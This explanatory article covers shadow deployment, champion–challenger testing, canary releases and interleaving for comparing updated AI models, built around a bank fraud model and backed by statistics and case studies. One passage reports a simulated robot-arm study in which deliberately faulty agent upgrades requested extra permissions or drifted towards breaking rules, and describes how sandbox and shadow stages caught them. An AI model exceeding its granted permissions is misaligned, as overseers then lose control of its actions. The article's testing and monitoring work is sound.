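# Shadow deployment, champion–challenger testing and interleaving of updated AI models

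## What are shadow deployment, champion–challenger testing and interleaving?

Shadow deployment, champion–challenger testing and interleaving are ways of comparing an updated AI model with the model it may replace, using real cases from live operation instead of a prepared test set. Companies often update their AI models by retraining them on newer data, changing their design or buying newer ones. After each update, they need to know whether the new version is better than the old one, and whether it is worse in some way that nobody has noticed yet. The model now in production is called the champion, and the updated model that may replace it is called the challenger, or candidate.

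The example here is a bank's fraud-detection model, which scores every card payment for how likely it is to be fraudulent. The bank's software refuses payments with very high scores, allows those with low scores, and sends the rest to human investigators, who review the most suspicious first. The bank has used its current model, the champion, for two years. Its data scientists have now trained a challenger on more recent payments, and it did better than the champion on their test set. The bank has to decide whether to switch.

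### The methods in one example

In a shadow deployment, the bank sends a copy of each live payment to the challenger, but the champion alone determines what happens to the payment. The bank logs the challenger's scores without customers noticing, and its data scientists can study the payments on which the two models disagree. They can learn only so much this way, because the challenger's scores never affect a payment. An outcome is what happened in the world after someone used a model's output. Here, either the payment proved genuine or the customer reported it as theft. If the champion refused a payment that the challenger would have let through, that payment has no outcome, and nobody can say for certain which model was right.

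Replay works the same way, but with a delay. The bank records its payments and later runs the challenger on the recordings at whatever speed it chooses, so it can run a model on payments made before the model existed.

In a champion–challenger test, the bank gives the challenger a random share of real payments, say 5%, and acts on its scores for those payments, while the champion handles the rest. Before the test starts, the bank writes down a promotion rule, the condition under which the challenger becomes champion. The rule might require lower fraud losses after three months with no rise in wrongly refused payments. In *How to Get Started with Adaptive Control*, James Taylor, a guest writer on the blog of the credit-scoring company FICO, stresses the importance of choosing the payments at random. If the challenger got only the payments from one region, for instance, a difference in losses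 might come from the region rather than the model.

An A/B test also randomly assigns each user one of two versions, and writers disagree about whether it differs from champion–challenger testing. The consultancy Bain, in *Act now triple your direct marketing effectiveness*, treats "champion-challenger" and "A/B testing" as two names for one method. FICO, in *The Benefits of Champion/Challenger Testing in Decision Management*, distinguishes them by how they divide traffic. A challenger usually gets under 10%, whereas an A/B test usually splits traffic evenly. FICO also claims that only champion–challenger testing can try several alternatives at once, which is doubtful, since an experimenter can add a third group to an A/B test. The more useful difference is that an A/B test treats the two versions as equals and estimates the gap between them, whereas a champion–challenger test keeps the old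 model unless the new one meets a stated condition. Giving the new model a small share of traffic limits the damage if it is bad, but also slows learning.

In a canary release, the bank moves a small part of its traffic to the challenger and watches closely, ready to move it back. *Continuous deployment*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes increasing that share over time until the new model has all the traffic. A canary release is mostly for catching failures early, such as scores that arrive too late or a sudden jump in refusals. It doesn't need to run long enough for the bank to learn which payments were fraudulent.

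Interleaving works only where a model's output is a ranked list, so the bank can use it for the investigators' list but not for automatic refusals. Software merges the champion's and challenger's rankings into one list without favouring either, and the investigators do not know which model supplied which payment. When an investigator marks a payment as worth pursuing, the model that supplied it gets the credit. Some investigators may be much stricter than others, but each judges both models' suggestions, so their strictness affects both models alike.

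| Method | Whose output the user gets | Do both models process the same case? | What the owner measures | Who bears the candidate's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow deployment | The champion's | Yes, at about the same time | Differences between the two outputs; faults, speed and load | Nobody, provided that the copied requests trigger no real actions |
| Replay | The champion's, at the time of the original request | Yes, the challenger later | Differences between the two outputs on recorded requests | Nobody |
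| Champion–challenger test | The champion's in most cases, the challenger's in a small random share | No | Outcomes in each group, set against the promotion rule | The people in the challenger's share |
| A/B test | One version's, by random assignment, often half and half | No | The difference in average outcomes or behaviour between the groups | Everyone in the group with the new version |
| Canary release | The challenger's in a small share of cases that grows | No | Faults, speed, cost and quality | A few people at first, then everyone |
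| Interleaving | A blend of both | Yes | Which model's items the user chooses | Every user in the test, though the champion's items sit on the same list |

The last two columns show that the methods that put nobody at risk also produce no outcomes from the challenger's own decisions, so owners tend to use several methods in sequence. FICO advises running a new strategy on historical data first, to see whether a live test is worthwhile. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026), a review of how software teams build and release AI systems, describes a similar progression that starts with shadow deployments, followed by canary releases that compare quality, speed and cost, and A/B tests that measure effects on the business.

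### Where the methods came from

Champion–challenger testing developed in consumer credit and direct marketing, two businesses that make the same small decision many times. FICO says that its TRIAD system, which lenders use to manage credit accounts and run such tests, dates from the mid-1980s. This is the vendor's own account, but it fits the period when large British banks took up credit scoring. By March 2007 the term appeared in the *Glossary* for examiners of credit card lenders from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises banks in the United States. Direct marketers arrived at much the same design because failed mailings are expensive: *Direct Mail*, from the British trade body DMA, recommends splits of 90/10 or 80/20 as a lower-risk way to try a new idea. Shadowing came from web software, often under the name "dark launching". Facebook (2008) used that phrase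 for the weeks before it opened its chat service to 70 million users, when ordinary Facebook pages connected to the chat servers and simulated messages without showing anything on the screen. This was a load test of a new service, with no older version to compare. *Deploying Machine Learning Models in Shadow Mode* (2019), a practitioner's guide, applies the idea to models, to check both that the new system can handle the load and that it handles its inputs as intended. Interleaving came from research on search engines in the early 2000s, where clicks on ranked results were an easily collected sign of which results people preferred.

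### Why an offline test set is not enough

All of these methods require more resources than an offline test, in which data scientists run both models on stored cases with known answers and count the errors. The offline test is still worth doing, but it has two weaknesses that more careful scoring will not fix.

A lender learns whether a loan was good only after the borrower has had time to repay it, so even the newest case with a known outcome is already old. Thomas, in *Consumer Credit Modelling*, notes that lenders usually built their models from people who had applied more than two years earlier, assuming that creditworthiness does not change with time. Jon Hinder, a credit risk consultant, estimated the delay for slower lenders in a conference debate, Hinder, Groom and colleagues' *Credit Scoring methods and applications are stuck in the 1980s* (2009). These lenders wait twelve months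 for outcomes and spend four to six more building and installing the model, and some then wait another twelve before first checking its performance. By then, their data is about two and a half years out of date.

This matters more when conditions change quickly. Hand writes in *Good practice in retail credit scorecard assessment* that the predictive power of a scorecard (a statistical model that sorts customers by risk) gradually deteriorates. In 1996 a US bank regulator estimated in *Credit Card Lending*, part of the Comptroller's Handbook, that a scorecard stays useful for five to seven years where the applicants remain similar, but perhaps only two or three where the customer base is changing quickly. Fraud probably changes faster still, because fraudsters adapt their methods once a model starts to block them.

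The other weakness is that stored cases may not resemble real use, even when they are fresh. In lending, this is partly because the lender's records cover only the customers it accepted, as Hand and Adams (2011) point out in *Selection Bias in Credit Scorecard Evaluation*. Another part of the gap comes from the software around the model. *Deploying Machine Learning Models in Shadow Mode* gives an invented but believable example in which a bank builds a new credit model that needs a dozen extra pieces of information about each applicant. Because of a mistake between the research team and the live system, the live system uses an older version of one of them, which does not separate student loan payments from other spending. The tests pass. The model then gives some applicants slightly worse scores, and so slightly higher interest rates, but nothing changes enough to set off an alarm. Someone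 finds the bug three months later, after thousands of loans have gone out on the wrong terms.

The model worked correctly when the research team tested it, but the live system gave it faulty inputs. A shadow run would have had a good chance of exposing the error before it affected a customer, because the challenger would have received the same faulty inputs and someone could have compared its scores with those from the research environment. According to the guide, companies struggle to get the same assurance from a staging environment, a private copy of the live system. Realistic data are hard to create when the real data are sensitive, the copies become outdated, and few companies will pay for a copy as large as the original.

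Test scores are also less exact than they look. Hinder describes lenders who worry when a model's Gini coefficient, which measures how well it ranks bad borrowers below good ones, falls from 75% on the development data to 70% on new applicants. In his example, the development data held few defaults, so the true figure could have been anywhere from 68% to 82%, and the apparent fall might not be real. By the same reasoning, a challenger that beats the champion by a few points on a small test set might not be better.

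### Average quality and safety

Once the bank has a fair comparison on live payments, it still has to decide what "better" means. Average quality is how good the model's typical output is, while safety is how often and how badly the model causes harm. A single update can improve average quality and make safety worse.

In an invented example, the bank handles a million payments a month, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. The champion catches 700 of them and the challenger 750. Each model wrongly refuses 2,000 genuine payments, which a phone call usually resolves. Occasionally, a run of high scores leads the bank's software to freeze an innocent customer's whole account for days, so that rent and bills go unpaid. The champion causes two such freezes a month and the challenger 20. If every mistake counts equally, the challenger does better, with 2,270 errors to the champion's 2,302, even though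 it causes ten times as many account freezes, the most harmful error either model makes.

That comparison was fair, but the serious harm is rare, and an average gives a rare event little weight unless someone deliberately adds more. Averages can hide the severity of harm as well as its frequency. Hinder imagines two mortgage lenders, each with 100,000 loans and a 1% chance of default on each, so both expect about 1,000 defaults. One lends across the whole country, and the other lends within about 25 miles of its base, mostly to two or three kinds of customer. If the main local employer closes, only the regional lender faces ruin. More broadly, Hinder complained that credit modellers spent their effort on "chasing the Gini". He preferred a weaker model whose errors the lender understood to a stronger one that broke down when predicting actual losses.

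One remedy is to judge each measure separately instead of adding them all into a single score. In Alenezi's formal version, the owner lists the measures that matter, m₁, m₂ and so on, and sets a threshold for each, τ₁, τ₂ and so on. A system is acceptable only if it meets every threshold, so catching more fraud cannot make up for freezing more accounts. Because the owner has only a sample of cases, Alenezi also asks for a stated limit, δ, on the chance of passing a system that actually fails. With δ at 5%, a system that breaches a threshold would pass at most one time in twenty. This is a clear improvement on a single average, but it protects only against harms that someone thought to list, and a count of frozen accounts doesn't measure how each freeze affected the customer.

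Engineers often justify a system's safety with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case names the harms that could arise in that use and explains why the evidence shows that each will be rare or mild enough to accept. For the bank, the stated use might be scoring card payments where an investigator must approve any account freeze. Lower fraud losses in a champion–challenger test would then support the part of the safety case about fraud losses, but the bank would need separate evidence about the freezes.

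## How does a shadow run work, and what can it show?

The bank's challenger has passed its offline test, so a sensible next step is a shadow run. If the engineers are careless, the challenger can slow down payments, freeze real accounts or look better than it is.

### The steps of a run

1. The software that receives payments sends each one to the champion as usual and a copy to the challenger. Both carry the same identification number, so that the bank can match the results later. Many tools offer this as a setting. In Seldon's *Ambassador Shadow*, a tutorial for one of them, the engineer marks the new model as a shadow and chooses what share of traffic to copy, in this case 100%.
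2. The software calls the challenger asynchronously, which means that it does not wait for the answer. Customers get the champion's decision at the usual speed even if the challenger takes ten seconds or crashes. The engineers should still set a time limit and count late answers as failures, since the challenger would have to answer in time if it were in charge.
3. The engineers block side effects, meaning anything that a model's output changes in the outside world, such as freezing an account or texting a customer. They replace each one with a dummy that only records what would have happened. Some side effects are easy to miss. Suppose the bank counts how often its software has checked each card in the past hour, and the champion uses that count as a warning sign. If the challenger's checks add to the count, it doubles, and the champion starts refusing genuine payments.
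4. The software logs both scores, along with the inputs, the model versions, the time each model took and any errors.
5. Over the following weeks, customers report some of the payments as theft. The bank joins these outcomes to the logged scores by identification number. Payments that the champion refused never get an outcome.
6. The data scientists analyse the logs. They can study speed, crashes and missing inputs on the first day, but they need outcomes or human reviewers to measure accuracy.

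*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of models that might help doctors choose heart drugs, recommends using the shadow phase to find out how often data are missing, how fast the model answers, whether it does worse for some groups of patients and how often patients fall outside its scope. Shadowing is also useful when the model stays the same but the hardware or serving software changes. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) proposes a shadow stage for these changes as well as for new models, because live traffic has real request lengths and batch sizes (the number of requests a server handles together), which a fixed set of test questions does not reproduce.

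Large firms automate most of these steps. Uber's *Continuous Integration and Deployment for Machine Learning Online Serving and Models* (2021) describes a shadowing feature in the company's prediction service. An engineer chooses which model to shadow, which requests to copy and how long to run the test, usually days or weeks. The service can pause shadow models when it is under heavy load. Pausing them protects users, but the test then misses the busiest periods, when a slow model is most likely to fail.

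### Why both models need the same inputs at the same moment

Most models use more information than the request contains. For each payment, the bank's software looks up facts such as how many payments the card has made in the past hour. Engineers call these facts features, and many of them change constantly. If the software looks them up two seconds later for the challenger than for the champion, the card may have made another payment in between. The models might then disagree only because they had different information.

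A longer delay is worse. Suppose the bank runs the challenger overnight on the day's payments, using the customer records as they stand at midnight. By then the records include reports of stolen cards that came in after the payments, so the challenger would appear to catch frauds that no model could have caught when the payments were made. Data scientists call this leakage. To avoid it, researchers who built a model to predict homelessness, described in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), tested it by having it predict in real time.

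The usual solution is to look up each feature once and pass the same value to both models. Uber's service does this, and makes extra lookups only for features that the shadow model needs and the primary model does not. For replay, the equivalent is to store the feature values with each request instead of looking them up again later.

However, when the models share inputs, a wrong lookup gives both the same wrong value, and comparing their outputs may not reveal it. Engineers therefore need a separate check that compares live feature values with those the training software would have produced for the same case. Alenezi describes one safeguard, a feature store, which keeps a single definition of each feature for both training and live use. It helps only with the features in the store, not with raw inputs such as image files.

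*Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) offers a rule of thumb for telling data problems from an outdated model, which is to compare the live model with a small model fitted to recent data. If both do badly, the cause may be the features, the recorded outcomes or the software that delivers them. If the small model does much better, the world has probably changed since the live model was trained.

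### Learning from disagreements

Both models score the same payments, so the data scientists can compare them case by case, which statisticians call a paired analysis. Suppose each model makes 1,000,000 yes/no decisions and they agree on 980,000. On those payments the models are either both right or both wrong, so only the other 20,000 help show which model is better. When two models disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one is right, and here the champion is right on 8,000 and the challenger on 12,000.

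| | Challenger right | Challenger wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Champion right | 940,000 | 8,000 |
| Champion wrong | 12,000 | 40,000 |

In this table, the champion is right 94.8% of the time and the challenger 95.2%. The gain is (12,000 − 8,000) / 1,000,000, or 0.4 percentage points. The 940,000 and 40,000 are assumed, but the gain would be the same however the 980,000 agreements were split between right and wrong.

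The 8,000 cases are negative flips, payments that the champion handled correctly and the challenger got wrong. A challenger could also gain 0.4 points by being right in 4,000 disagreements and wrong in none, so readers cannot tell from the accuracy figure alone how many customers would be worse off.

McNemar's test is the standard way to check whether a gain like this could be luck. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to go one way as the other. The number that the challenger wins would then behave like the number of heads in a series of fair coin flips, or, as *The aggregation paradox for statistical rankings and nonparametric tests* puts it formally, follow a binomial distribution with probability 1/2. With *b* disagreements won by the champion and *c* by the challenger, the test statistic is

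(b − c)² / (b + c) = (8,000 − 12,000)² / 20,000 = 800.

If the two models were equally good, this number would exceed 3.84 only about one time in twenty, so a value of 800 is very unlikely to be due to chance. But with a million decisions, almost any real difference will pass the test, so the bank should care more about the size of the gain and the number of flips.

When the models disagree on only a few cases, the choice of test can change the conclusion. If the challenger wins 11 of 14 disagreements, an exact calculation from the coin-flip model gives a probability of 5.7% for a result at least this lopsided, which just misses the usual 5% cutoff. The mid-p test, a variant that counts only half the probability of the observed result, gives 3.5%. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared the options in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* and found that the exact test was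 too cautious and the mid-p version better. Both versions assume that the disagreements are independent. If one thief makes 500 payments with the same card and the models disagree on all of them, those disagreements are evidence about only one thief, so the bank should count by card instead of by payment.

The paired design also greatly reduces the work of labelling cases, which *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (2019) describes as a practical problem specific to testing machine learning models. Software can find the disagreements, so people need to judge only those, or a random sample of them. If reviewers checked 400 disagreements and found the same 60/40 split, they could estimate the gain at between about 0.2 and 0.6 points. Checking about 200 disagreements would give the bank an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large. If the bank instead checked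 the champion on one random set of payments and the challenger on another, it would need about 47,000 payments in each set for the same chance. Reviewers should not know which model gave which answer, in case they favour one.

If the bank reviews only the disagreements, it misses the 40,000 payments that both models get wrong. It learns that the challenger is 0.4 points better, but not whether the champion is right 95% or 70% of the time. Models trained on similar data probably make many of the same mistakes, so a small random sample of the agreements is worth checking too.

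When the models produce scores instead of decisions, the challenger may tend to give higher scores than the champion. Using the champion's cutoff for both will then produce thousands of disagreements that are little help in judging which model ranks payments better. The bank can avoid this by setting the challenger's cutoff so that both models refuse the same number of payments.

### What shadow runs have found

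Some of the best published evidence comes from hospitals, where researchers call a shadow run a silent trial. Usually there is no older model, so the new one is compared with doctors' normal practice. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, tested a model that uses ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which have a blockage that will need surgery. On test images set aside from the original data, the model had an AUROC of 0.90. AUROC measures how well a model ranks the blocked kidneys above the others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

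From August to December 2020, a research team ran the model on new patients' images while the clinicians treated the children as usual, without seeing the predictions. The model labelled all 523 kidneys as blocked, and its AUROC was 0.50.

The team first suspected that the patients had changed, since the new ones were younger and more of the blocked kidneys were on the right. Adding age and side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The original images were processed JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and when the team saved the new images as JPEGs before giving them to the model, the AUROC rose to 0.85. They then retrained the model on both sets of images and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, where the AUROC was 0.91 with age and side included and 0.92 without. They needed the second trial because they had used the first to repair the model,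 so the first was no longer an independent test.

Even the repaired model caught 97% to 99% of blocked kidneys only by wrongly flagging nearly half of the healthy ones. Kwong and colleagues also checked whether it worked for different groups of patients. It caught every blocked kidney among the girls, but this is weak evidence because only six of their 112 kidneys were blocked.

The design depended on hiding the predictions from surgeons, because a kidney counted as blocked if surgeons eventually operated on it. Surgeons who saw the predictions might have operated because of them, and the predictions would then have influenced the outcomes used to measure the model's accuracy.

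In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) measured how much shadowing adds to thorough testing in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system. They studied embodied agents, AI systems that control a physical body, using a simulated robot arm that grasps, aligns and places objects. For each of these three skills, they created six sound upgrades and eight with deliberate faults, such as asking for more permissions than the old version had or removing a way to recover from failure. Each upgrade that had not already been rejected went through a sandbox stage, with standard tasks and added disturbances, and then a shadow stage, in which the old and new versions received the same inputs but only the old one controlled the task.

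The sandbox made 60% of all detections and the shadow stage the other 40%. In an average run, the sandbox found 24 cases of drift towards breaking the robot's rules, 18 timeouts and 6 cases of weakened recovery. It found none of the cases in which the new version kept retrying a failed action, while the shadow stage found 8 of those and another 17 cases of drift.

The whole experiment, including the "live" input, was simulated, so real robots might give a very different figure from the 40% difference between the two simulated settings. The 40% also counts detections instead of upgrades. Each run had only 24 faulty upgrades, far fewer than the number of detections, so the result does not mean that shadowing caught 40% of the bad upgrades.

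Qin and colleagues also estimated that, without the shadow stage, the share of activated upgrades that led to unsafe behaviour would rise from 0% to 6.2%, while the task success rate would barely change, from 67.7% to 67.2%. If that is right, someone watching only the success rate would miss the increase in unsafe behaviour. The researchers calculated these figures from records of the full runs instead of running the system again without shadowing. The paper mentions a partial re-run that agreed to within two points, but elsewhere lists such re-runs as future work, so the estimate is provisional.

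Companies have published more about how widely they use shadowing than about what it catches. According to Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety*, over 75% of the company's critical live uses of machine learning include shadow testing, and Uber planned to reach 100% in the second half of 2025. Uber doesn't say how many faults the shadow runs found. It also gives teams full credit for shadowing if they run their own experiments on business measures such as conversion rates, so some of the 75% may be counted because of tests in which customers saw the new model's output.

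Medicine seems to be further behind. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found that silent trials had received less attention than building models or formally testing them with patients. Melissa McCradden, one of Kwong's co-authors, leads a project to write guidance for silent trials. She says in the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* that she would like the trials to become mandatory.

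### What a shadow run cannot show

A shadow run cannot show how people react to the challenger's output, because nobody sees it. The kidney model was meant to spare infants painful tests and speed up surgery for those who needed it. Two silent trials showed that it could rank kidneys well, but not whether doctors would order fewer tests after seeing its predictions. *TRIAGE*, a guide to evaluating medical AI, lists harms that appear only when clinicians use a model. They may tire of its alerts and ignore them, or trust it too much. *AI as an intervention* recommends using silent trials to choose models before running an expensive randomised trial, which can measure the effect on patients.

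The homelessness study shows the same limit with real outcomes. In September 2022, the model listed 100 people at risk of becoming homeless within a year. The local rental assistance programme kept choosing people in its usual way. By the end of August 2023, 22 of the 100 had used homelessness services, which matched the accuracy the researchers expected. Only 12 of the 100 had received rental assistance, and the researchers counted 17 people whom the model would have selected for help and the existing process missed. This is good evidence that the model finds people in need, but not that rental assistance would have kept them housed. Some of the 12 may have stayed housed because of the assistance, in which case the model was more accurate than the count suggests. The researchers planned a randomised trial to find out whether the assistance works.

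The problem grows when one decision affects the next. Suppose the challenger would have refused a thief's first payment, but the champion allowed it and the thief made ten more. The challenger then scores ten payments that might never have happened if it had been in charge. Conversations with a language model raise the same problem because each question depends on the previous answer. Since the challenger's decisions never take effect, data scientists can only estimate their consequences, using a simulation or a statistical method, and any error in the estimate carries over into the comparison of the two models.

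A shadow run is easier to judge when nobody's reaction to a prediction could change the outcome. A model that forecasts cash withdrawals from a bank's machines is easy to judge this way, because customers withdraw roughly the same amount whatever the forecast, provided the machines don't run out. Hospital stays are a similar case. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a model that predicted how long each child would stay at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. It ran on 1,052 admissions in the first half of 2024, and the hospital stored the predictions where clinicians could not see them and later compared them with the actual stays. A fraud model is much harder to judge in a shadow run, because its purpose is to change what happens to a payment.

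### What it costs

The most obvious cost is computing, because every copied request needs a second prediction, or inference. Shadowing all of the traffic with a model of the same size doubles the bill for running models. Uber, whose systems make more than 15 million predictions a second at peak, can limit shadowing to the sample of requests it was already going to log. Copying 5% of requests adds only about 5% to the bill. In the bank's example, that would still yield about 1,000 disagreements, which is enough to compare average accuracy but may include few or none of the rarest errors.

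Shadowing also carries some risk. Uber loads several models into the same container, the software package in which they run, and warns that one bad model can interrupt the others. Its engineers therefore have each new model make predictions on example data before it reaches the live service.

Human review can cost more than the computing. If a reviewer takes two minutes per payment, judging all 20,000 disagreements would take about 670 hours, or roughly four months of one person's work. A random sample of 400 would take less than two days.

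If fraud reports take two months to arrive, the bank keeps its weaker model for at least that long, and in the example that model makes 4,000 more errors per million decisions than the challenger would have made. A model may also be replaced before its outcomes arrive. Uber retrains many of its models daily or weekly, too often to wait for slow outcomes each time. Its fully automatic shadow mode mainly checks whether the new model's predictions have drifted, which takes far less time but can't show which model is right.

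## When does a challenger replace the champion?

A bank has to use the challenger for real decisions about some customers to see how they respond, and it has to fix the rule for promoting the challenger beforehand. Lenders, debt collectors and direct marketers all run such tests in much the same way.

### Setting up the test

Suppose the bank in the fraud example also uses a scorecard to decide who gets a personal loan, and its data scientists have built two challengers. It could send 90% of new applicants to the champion and 5% to each challenger. Software usually does this by converting each customer's ID number into a random-looking number from 0 to 99, with 0–89 assigned to the champion, 90–94 to one challenger and 95–99 to the other. The result depends only on the ID, so a customer who applies twice is assigned to the same model. It also prevents loan officers from sending the safest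 applicants to the model they prefer.

The bank then writes a test plan. *Champion/Challenger collections strategy testing* (2009), by the credit-data company Experian, lists what the plan for a debt-collection test needs, including objectives, the design of the new strategy, the sample size, success criteria and a timetable. The bank has to write the plan before it sees the results, because afterwards it can usually find some measure on which the challenger won. Under Experian's rule, the challenger wins if the test "achieves or exceeds expectations", so the rule is only as strict as the expectations in the plan.

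The success measure and the outcome window (the period over which the bank follows each customer) depend on the business. A marketer might count replies to a letter within six weeks, while a lender might count defaults, defined as three missed payments within twelve months of the loan. A window that is too short can favor the wrong strategy. If a collections team phones debtors every day, some may pay this month instead of next without paying more in total, but a 30-day window would make the calls look successful.

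Experian also advises checking for operational limits before extending a winning strategy to everyone. A collections strategy may do well on 5% of debtors because the ten best agents make all the calls, and the bank can't hire 190 more like them.

### How many accounts the test needs

Suppose 4.0% of the champion's borrowers default, and the bank hopes that one challenger, which approves the same share of applicants, will bring this down to 3.6%. With two groups of equal size, the number of accounts needed in each is

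n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two default rates, 0.040 and 0.036. The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, counting errors in both directions, so a challenger that is no better than the champion has a 2.5% chance of winning by luck. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, meaning that the test will detect a real improvement of this size four times in five. The formula gives about 36,000 accounts in each group. The bank would expect 1,440 defaults in one and 1,296 in the other, so the whole decision rests on a difference of 144 defaults.

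Smaller improvements cost far more to detect. Telling 4.0% from 3.8% takes about 147,000 accounts in each group.

The bank also has to follow every account for the full window. If it makes 10,000 loans a month, it needs about seven months to fill two groups of 36,000 and another twelve to follow the last loans for a year, or 19 months. Under the 90/5/5 split, each challenger needs only about 18,000 accounts, because the champion's group is so large that its default rate is known almost exactly. But at 5% of new loans, each challenger takes three years to collect that many, so the whole test takes four years, more than twice as long, though it exposes half as many borrowers to each challenger.

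### Forms of promotion rule

A promotion rule converts these results into a decision. Let d be the champion's default rate in the test minus the challenger's, so that a positive d favours the challenger. The standard error measures how much d would vary by luck from one test to another:

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

The lower end of the 95% confidence interval is L = d − 1.96 × SE, which is roughly the smallest gain that fits the data.

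| Rule | Promote the challenger if |
|---|---|
| Superiority | L > 0 |
| Non-inferiority with margin M | L > −M |
| Expected profit | N × (π₂ − π₁) > C |
| Guardrails | The main rule is met, and Lⱼ > −Mⱼ for every guardrail measure j |

**Superiority** requires evidence that the challenger is better. If the test comes out as the bank hoped, d is 0.40 percentage points, SE is 0.14 and L is 0.12, so the challenger wins. The rule favours the champion, because any measured gain below about 0.28 points fails. A challenger that was truly 0.2 points better would pass only about 28% of the time.

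**Non-inferiority** suits a challenger with some other advantage, such as being cheaper to run or easier to explain to customers. The bank chooses a margin, the largest loss it will accept in exchange for that advantage. Suppose the margin is 0.4 points, and 4.1% of the challenger's borrowers default, against 4.0% of the champion's. With 36,000 accounts in each group, L is −0.39, which is above −0.4, so the challenger passes even though it might be nearly 0.4 points worse.

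People often confuse the non-inferiority rule with a finding of "no significant difference", which is much easier to achieve. If the bank tests only 1,000 accounts in each group, and 40 borrowers default under the champion and 55 under the challenger, the difference is not statistically significant, but only because the test was too small to detect a rise of more than a third. The non-inferiority rule would reject the challenger, because the data are also consistent with a default rate more than three percentage points higher.

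Repeated non-inferiority tests can let the default rate rise gradually. Five successive challengers could each be 0.4 points worse than the model before and still pass, and if all five did, the rate would go from 4.0% to 6.0%. The bank can guard against this by also comparing each challenger with a fixed reference, such as an older model that still handles a small random share of loans.

**Expected profit** addresses a weakness in the default rate, which a lender can always lower by refusing more people. Let a be the share of applicants approved, p the default rate among them, g the profit on a repaid loan and ℓ the loss on a default. The expected profit per applicant is

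π = a × [(1 − p) × g − p × ℓ]

If g is $200 and ℓ is $3,000, a champion that approves 60% of applicants with 4.0% defaults earns $43.20 per applicant. A challenger that approves 50% with 3.6% defaults earns only $42.40, despite its lower default rate. Under the rule in the table, the bank multiplies the gain per applicant by N, the number of applicants it expects before the next update, and compares the result with C, the cost of switching.

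This rule doesn't require statistical significance. If switching is cheap, there is a good argument for choosing the model with the higher estimated profit, since keeping a worse champion is also a mistake. The argument weakens if the challenger might fail in an expensive way that the estimate leaves out. The bank has seen the champion's failures for years and knows roughly what they cost.

**Guardrails** are measures, such as complaints or wrongly frozen accounts, that can block a challenger's promotion even if it wins. Like Alenezi's thresholds, they stop gains on one measure from offsetting losses on another. Since the challenger must pass all of them, adding guardrails never makes a false promotion more likely, but it makes a good challenger harder to promote. If a harmless challenger has an independent 80% chance of passing each of five guardrails, it has only a 33% chance of passing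 them all. The bank can raise that chance with a larger test or wider margins.

A guardrail that vetoes the challenger only when the increase in harm is statistically significant would rarely work against rare harms. In the fraud example, the challenger froze 20 innocent customers' accounts per million payments. With 5% of payments for three months, it would freeze about three, too few to estimate the true rate well.

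### Early looks and many challengers

All of these calculations assume that the bank looks at the results once, at the planned end. In practice, managers look every month and want to stop when the challenger is ahead. If the challenger is really no better than the champion, its measured lead will still rise and fall by chance, and each look is another opportunity to promote it by mistake. The chance of promoting it is 2.5% with one look, about 7% with five evenly spaced looks, and about 10% with ten.

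Testing several challengers has a similar effect. If the bank tries ten worthless challengers over a few years, the chance that at least one wins is about 22%. If it also looks at each test five times, the chance rises to about 50%.

One way to correct for early looks is to require a larger lead at each look than the usual 1.96 standard errors. With five looks, the O'Brien–Fleming method sets the cutoffs at 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04, so only a very large lead ends the test early. This brings the chance of a false promotion back to 2.5% and needs only about 3% more accounts than a test with a single look. The Pocock method uses a cutoff of 2.41 at every look. It stops sooner when the challenger is much better, but the full test needs about 23% more accounts than a single-look test.

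Another method, the sequential likelihood ratio test, lets the bank check the results as often as it likes. If the two groups are the same size and the models are equally good, each new default is equally likely to come from either group. If the true default rates are 4.0% for the champion and 3.6% for the challenger, about 52.6% of defaults will come from the champion's group. The bank starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 1.053 (0.526/0.5) for each default in the champion's group and by 0.947 (0.474/0.5) for each one in the challenger's. It can promote the challenger as soon as the score reaches 40, because if the models are equally good, the chance of that happening is at most one in forty, however long the test runs. If the challenger's true rate is 3.6%, reaching 40 takes about 2,700 defaults on average, roughly as many as the fixed test would collect, but some tests would run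 much longer.

Stopping a test early saves less in lending than in marketing because lending outcomes arrive so late. In the 19-month test, the bank makes its last test loan in the eighth month, before any borrower has completed the twelve-month window, so the first outcomes arrive too late to reduce the number of people in the test.

When there are several challengers, the simplest correction is to divide the permitted error rate by the number of challengers. With two, the cutoff rises from 1.96 to 2.24, and each challenger's group has to be about 21% larger.

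Even when a challenger is truly better, its test result tends to overstate the gain, because a challenger is more likely to pass when chance inflates its result. Among challengers that are truly 0.2 points better, those that pass a test with 36,000 accounts in each group would show an average gain of about 0.37 points. If the bank budgets for that figure, the actual gain will probably fall short. Keeping a small random share of customers on the old champion after the promotion gives the bank a second estimate without this bias.

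### What bank supervisors have asked for

For fifteen years, the main American text on updating a bank's models was the Federal Reserve's SR 11-7, guidance it issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The two agencies described "parallel outcomes analysis", in which a bank tests the forecasts of both the original and the adjusted model against actual outcomes (OCC, 2011). If the adjusted model did not outperform the original, the agencies wrote, it probably needed more changes, or even a complete redesign, before it replaced the original.

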